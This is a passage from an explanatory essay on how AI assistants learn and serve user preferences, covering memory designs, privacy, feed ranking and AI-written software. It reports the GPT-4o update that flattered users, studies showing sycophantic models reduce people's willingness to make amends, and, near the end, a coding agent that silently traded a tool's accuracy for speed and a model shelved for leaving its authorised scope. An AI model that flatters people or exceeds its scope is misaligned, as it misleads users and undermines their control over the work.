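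The twins' answers also failed to reflect changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the twins' answers put it at 46% both times. Their estimates were nearly right for Democrats, whose opinion had hardly moved since he took office, but up to 19 points too high for Republicans, whose approval had fallen. A twin of the receptionist could make the same mistake if she came to dislike the booking program after the agent had collected its data.

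### Remembering a preference and using it well

Most people will never sit through a two-hour interview for an AI assistant, so it has to learn about them from ordinary conversations and apply what it remembers to new requests. Suppose the receptionist tells an agent that she hates pop-up windows, and a month later asks for a warning when two patients have the same slot. A good assistant would remember her dislike and put the warning somewhere else without being told. It would also notice if she had since changed her mind, and it would not remove pop-ups from a program for a colleague who likes them.

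*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question to which it applies. The ten models it tested often failed to apply a preference unprompted in a long conversation. PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), also tests whether a model notices that a preference has changed, which PrefEval doesn't. Its more than 180 histories follow 20 fictional people whose preferences change with events in their lives. According to *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), even the best models of early 2025 had trouble keeping up with these changes.

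More recent models still lose track of preferences. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested conversations of about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Models followed preferences less well as the conversation grew, and the GPT-5 series declined more sharply than the others. Performance also fell when more unrelated conversation came between the preference and the final question, even though the total length stayed the same. These tests date from March 2026, before Astra. Astra made better use of its earlier reasoning in ARC-AGI-3, so it might do better on these tests.

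It is also useful to know whether a model failed to learn a preference or failed to act on it. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) gives the model a description of the user along with the question, so it tests whether the model can tailor its answer but not whether it could have worked out the description. *PersonaMem-v2* tests that harder part, because its users reveal preferences indirectly while asking for help with something else.

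An assistant's ability to ignore a preference when appropriate is harder to measure. If a test awards points only for following preferences, an assistant that applies them everywhere will get full marks. The test would also need cases where the right answer ignores information about the user. For example, an assistant with information about the receptionist's back trouble should use it when she asks for a chair, but not mention it in a letter to her manager about holiday dates. *PersonaMem-v2* includes sensitive personal information of this kind, but the three other benchmarks in its comparison, including PrefEval, do not.

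### Four ways to build a memory

The simplest design puts everything the person has ever said into the model's context, the text it can process at once. No information is discarded before the model answers, but the context eventually fills up, and as the text grows, each answer costs more and models use preferences less reliably.

In a second design, a model writes down what seems worth remembering after each conversation and reads these notes before the next one. Notes can preserve most of the useful information. When Park and colleagues replaced their transcripts with bullet-point summaries, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Peng and colleagues cut their data on each person to about a tenth of its length and found almost no difference.

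Notes are limited because somebody has to decide what will matter later. If the receptionist once said that a couple share an email address, a summary of the conversation might leave it out. A note can also record a guess as a fact. Park and colleagues' interviewer took notes during interviews, and their example note describes a participant who enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire as "outdoorsy", perhaps spending a lot of time outdoors. If later conversations rely on the note, the model may never check whether that is still true.

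Retrieval leaves old conversations in storage and searches them when a new request arrives. Usually, software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and fetches the passages closest to the request. *AI PERSONA* (2024) tested a version that looked up earlier conversations containing similar requests. Retrieval keeps the original wording, but the most similar passages aren't always the most relevant. A request for appointment reminders would probably bring up earlier conversations about text messages, but it might miss a remark about who shares an email address. A search can also return an old preference without the later conversation in which the person dropped it.

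The fourth design changes the model's weights, the values that training adjusts. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on interviews, surveys and answers from some participants and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5. But this training taught the model how people in general answer those questions, and it still needed information about each new person in its context. In the games, the trained model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Training a separate copy for each user would come closer to a personal long-term memory, an ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero. But training can make a model worse at other things, and a fact is much harder to find and delete in the weights than in a file of notes.

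Products can combine these designs, for instance by keeping short notes and searching the full conversations when the notes are not enough. According to *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), earlier studies did not establish which kinds of personal history and retrieved memory help predict a person's answers.

### A correct prediction of the wrong request

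Even a perfect twin of the receptionist could lead the agent to build the wrong program. When asked what the clinic needs, the twin would request online booking and leave out backups, as she did. The experiments above would count both the request and the omission as correct, because they score a twin against what the person says or does.

Conversely, an answer that counts as a mistake might be useful. When Peng and colleagues asked about fees and surcharges, the twins' answers showed more knowledge than those of the people they represented. A twin that accounts for all the fees when choosing a phone contract poorly imitates someone who never reads the terms, but she might be better off with its choice. This resembles the idea of serving the preferences a person would have if she were well informed.

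Relying on this would be a mistake, though. In the games, the twins' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money, while many participants gave some money away. A model that treated this generosity as an error would replace the participants' values with a standard of rational choice.

A twin is safer when the person can correct its guesses. In the earlier example of the two booking designs, consulting a twin that was right 73% of the time would be worth 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 10 = 4.6, compared with 9 for asking the receptionist and getting the right answer. The twin would be the better choice for minor details, where a mistake does less harm than an interruption, as long as she could easily change them afterwards.

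### The privacy cost

A good twin requires data that many people would not want a software supplier to have. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists the data its models received about each panel member, including household income, county, disability, religious attendance and votes in two elections, plus 71 answers on subjects such as belief in God and transgender athletes. Park and colleagues' interviewer asked participants about arrests, including those of family and friends, who had not agreed to take part.

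Removing names does not make such a life story anonymous. Park and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms, but warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from their data than present ones can. Participants have 25 years to withdraw their data. The researchers have not released the interviews and say they won't use them commercially.

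People also reveal information they don't state directly. In the interviews, participants stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. People deciding what to tell an assistant can't easily foresee what it will deduce.

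The benefit of additional data falls quickly. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the twins' accuracy dropped from 69.4% to 67.1%, compared with 60.4% for twins given only demographic facts. One fifth of the interview therefore provided about three quarters of the improvement over demographic facts. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because the shortened transcripts still included bits from every part of a two-hour conversation. But an assistant can probably learn much of what is useful for questions like these without recording everything.

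Predicting choices may require records of what people do. Park and colleagues suggest adding such records because interviews did not help predict behaviour in the games. They cite research in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent. For the receptionist, such a record would show which calendar view she actually uses and how often she moves an appointment. It would also contain patients' names and the reasons for their visits, and she could not consent on the patients' behalf.

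## What deployed assistants and AI-written software show

Companies with popular products already record, on a huge scale, what people click on, how long they stay and which answers they rate highly. In April 2025, OpenAI learned that people can use and approve of a product that serves them badly.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

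The cause probably lay in the reward signals, the scores that determine which answers training reinforces. OpenAI combines several, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

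OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those it required before a launch measured flattery. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings, choices and usage with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test instead and released it.

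OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems like flattery, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for flattery before each launch and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let people choose between several default personalities, because "a single default can't capture every preference". Choice helps when people's tastes differ, but it does little to reduce flattery, since the people who most enjoy it can choose the most flattering personality.

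User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days of the full release, so it can be useful. The mistake was to train on quick reactions to single answers as if they measured how well the model served people.

### Do people prefer answers that serve them worse?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models said they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Random guessing would have produced about the same rate, so this result alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the posters or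 judging poorly. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence of flattery.

Two experiments then measured how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. The table shows how flattery changed participants' answers, compared with criticism.

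| What participants reported | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

If the Reddit readers judged the quarrels correctly, people in the first experiment rated the worse advice more highly. Participants also described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, so they didn't seem to notice the flattery.

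The second experiment is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The critical version was also extreme. It was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and most people would probably dislike talking to it. Testing whether people prefer flattery to good advice would require comparing the flattering version with a balanced assistant. The "dependence" in the paper's title is an intention that people stated after one conversation or reply, which is weak evidence about what they do over months. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may flatter people less.

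The same preference could affect software. Suppose the receptionist tells an agent that online booking will free up her phone line. If the agent calls this an excellent idea and starts work, she may well rate it higher than one that first asks why people are calling. Training on her ratings would then teach the agent to skip a question that might have revealed what she needs.

### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted

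Many products rank content by what people are likely to click on, share or linger over, rather than by opinions they give directly, such as a thumbs-up. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

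The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. The last column converts them into the chance that a tweet chosen by the algorithm would score higher than one from the recent set, assuming ratings roughly follow a bell curve. 50% means no difference.

| What participants rated | Effect of the algorithm | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | 52% |
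| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 | 45% |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | 63% |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | 53% |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But judged by what people said they wanted, it was barely better than showing them the latest tweets, and for politics it was worse. This is roughly what one would expect if people sometimes act on impulses they don't endorse, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. However, the effects on what people wanted were small, and the algorithm made readers slightly happier as well as angrier, so it was not simply showing them things they hated.

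Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's tweets, about twenty per person, by what that person had said they wanted. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards their opponents. If people need to hear criticism of their own side to make good political decisions, a feed that follows their stated wishes could meet that need less well than the algorithm did. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents, which people might have been happy to see. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

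### More code and more apps, but no more use

If people lacked the software they needed mainly because there were too few programmers, cheaper programming should produce more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work unattended. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

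| Output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the release figure leaves out unattended agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

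Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, if one stage produces $A$ times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage produces $G$ times as much. With the values that best fit the data on autocomplete,

$$G = \left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

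In a model that Demirer and colleagues call highly stylised, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43%. Even unlimited output from the first stage would raise the next by only 59%, because people would have no time to deal with the rest. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, and unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. This limit applies less to newer agents, because they also do some of the later work. The model starts when somebody writes code, so a program that nobody needed counts as output like any other.

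Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to see whether the extra software reached people. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

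Demirer and colleagues suggest that either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They think they can rule out a third, that the new apps suit their users better without increasing total use. They argue that people who switched to a better app would give it at least ten ratings. This argument is less convincing because the share of apps that reach ten ratings can fall while their number grows. If monthly releases doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number with at least ten would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Some people with unusual tastes may therefore have found a better app, even though most new apps attracted almost no users.

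The study is fairly good evidence that a shortage of code was not preventing more popular apps from appearing in the app stores. It is much weaker evidence about unmet needs. It leaves out software that organisations build for their own use, so it would miss a program that solved the clinic's problem perfectly. If the receptionist put that program in an app store, it might get three ratings, and the study would then count it among the apps that failed to find an audience.

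### Programs people describe to an AI

In early 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it closely. When something breaks, the user pastes in the error message and asks for a fix. People with no programming training can now make software this way.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a non-programmer made an app for managing school trips, a task that she and her colleagues struggled with at work. She wrote a specification, tested the result and had the AI fix the bugs, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got her app without expert help. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) reports early promise among clinicians with little or no coding experience, "although with important caveats". Enthusiasts wrote both papers, and people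 whose attempts failed are less likely to write about them.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of material published outside academic journals, describes people who abandoned projects when the code became too buggy or complex. Some accepted code without checking it, and others relied on the AI to catch its own mistakes. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) describes a "prompt spiral", in which the AI keeps proposing a fix that has already failed. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) concluded that non-professionals would probably struggle to make complex software by vibe coding. The experienced developers observed for the study planned new features carefully and reviewed the AI's code.

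Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, and such spirals are probably rarer now. But someone who can't read code still depends on the agent for every repair, and she can ask for one only if she notices the fault. She will see a broken button but may miss a flaw that lets any patient look up another patient's appointments.

She also has to realise that a program might help. *Software as Content* (2026) argues that vibe coding mainly reaches people who already think in terms of software. It proposes that an assistant should create small applications during a conversation, without the user deciding to build anything. The paper is promoting its own alternative, but the obstacle seems real, because a receptionist who thinks of a busy phone as part of the job won't ask anyone for a program to fix it.

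### Thirty-seven tools for blind people

AI-written software has the most to offer people whose needs are too unusual for companies to serve. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues worked with five blind or low-vision people, who were also co-authors. Over two months, the five made 37 tools by describing them to a coding agent. Each tool used a phone's camera and gave its output as speech, sounds or vibration.

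Some of the tools met needs that no commercial product did. One helped its maker find the right car when he ordered an Uber, and another described the hand gestures of people around him. A third measured the light in a room. An existing app did this with tones, but the tool's maker wanted spoken descriptions as well, because a Braille display could present them to someone who was both deaf and blind. Other tools sped up familiar chores, such as sorting a pile of post. The man who made the car finder was also pleased with a tool that read his kitchen scale, but he pointed out that he could buy a talking scale for $20 or $30.

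The number of tools is a poor measure of demand because the researchers asked each person for at least four in each month-long phase. Many of the tools didn't work well. The person who made the car finder had no success with their first five tools. A guide for walking in a straight line needed to remember the starting view, which the system couldn't do. A tool for reading Braille produced text that wasn't there. A tool for locating food on a plate was supposed to use clock positions, but a navigation rule in the agent's general instructions limited it to the top half of the clock.

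Repairs could make the software worse. Another participant was happy with the accuracy of his own car finder but found it slow, so he asked the agent to speed it up. The agent switched to a faster but less capable vision model, and the accuracy collapsed. A more capable agent might have warned him about the trade-off, but capability doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect what a user has asked for. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

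The five participants were also unusually well equipped to deal with failures. They included a software engineer, an accessibility engineer and two doctoral students in computing and information science. When the post sorter didn't use its maker's reasons for opening a letter, she searched the code and found that they had never reached the model reading her post. Most blind people couldn't do that, and they often can't check a tool's answer by looking. Seehorn and colleagues chose experts to see how much the technology could do when inexperience wasn't the problem. Their results show that AI can help software meet the needs of a wider range of people, but they don't yet show how far it does so for people without technical skills.

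The experience of one participant in the study by Seehorn and colleagues complicates their starting view that blind people know what they need and lack only the means to make it. He said that he and many other blind people get used to their ways of managing, which makes it hard to imagine anything different. He had already solved most of his basic problems, so he started to think about information he could do without but might enjoy. His tool for hand gestures began as a general video describer, which he narrowed after seeing what the model was good at. He could always have asked a sighted person to describe people's gestures, but he said that realistically he never would have.
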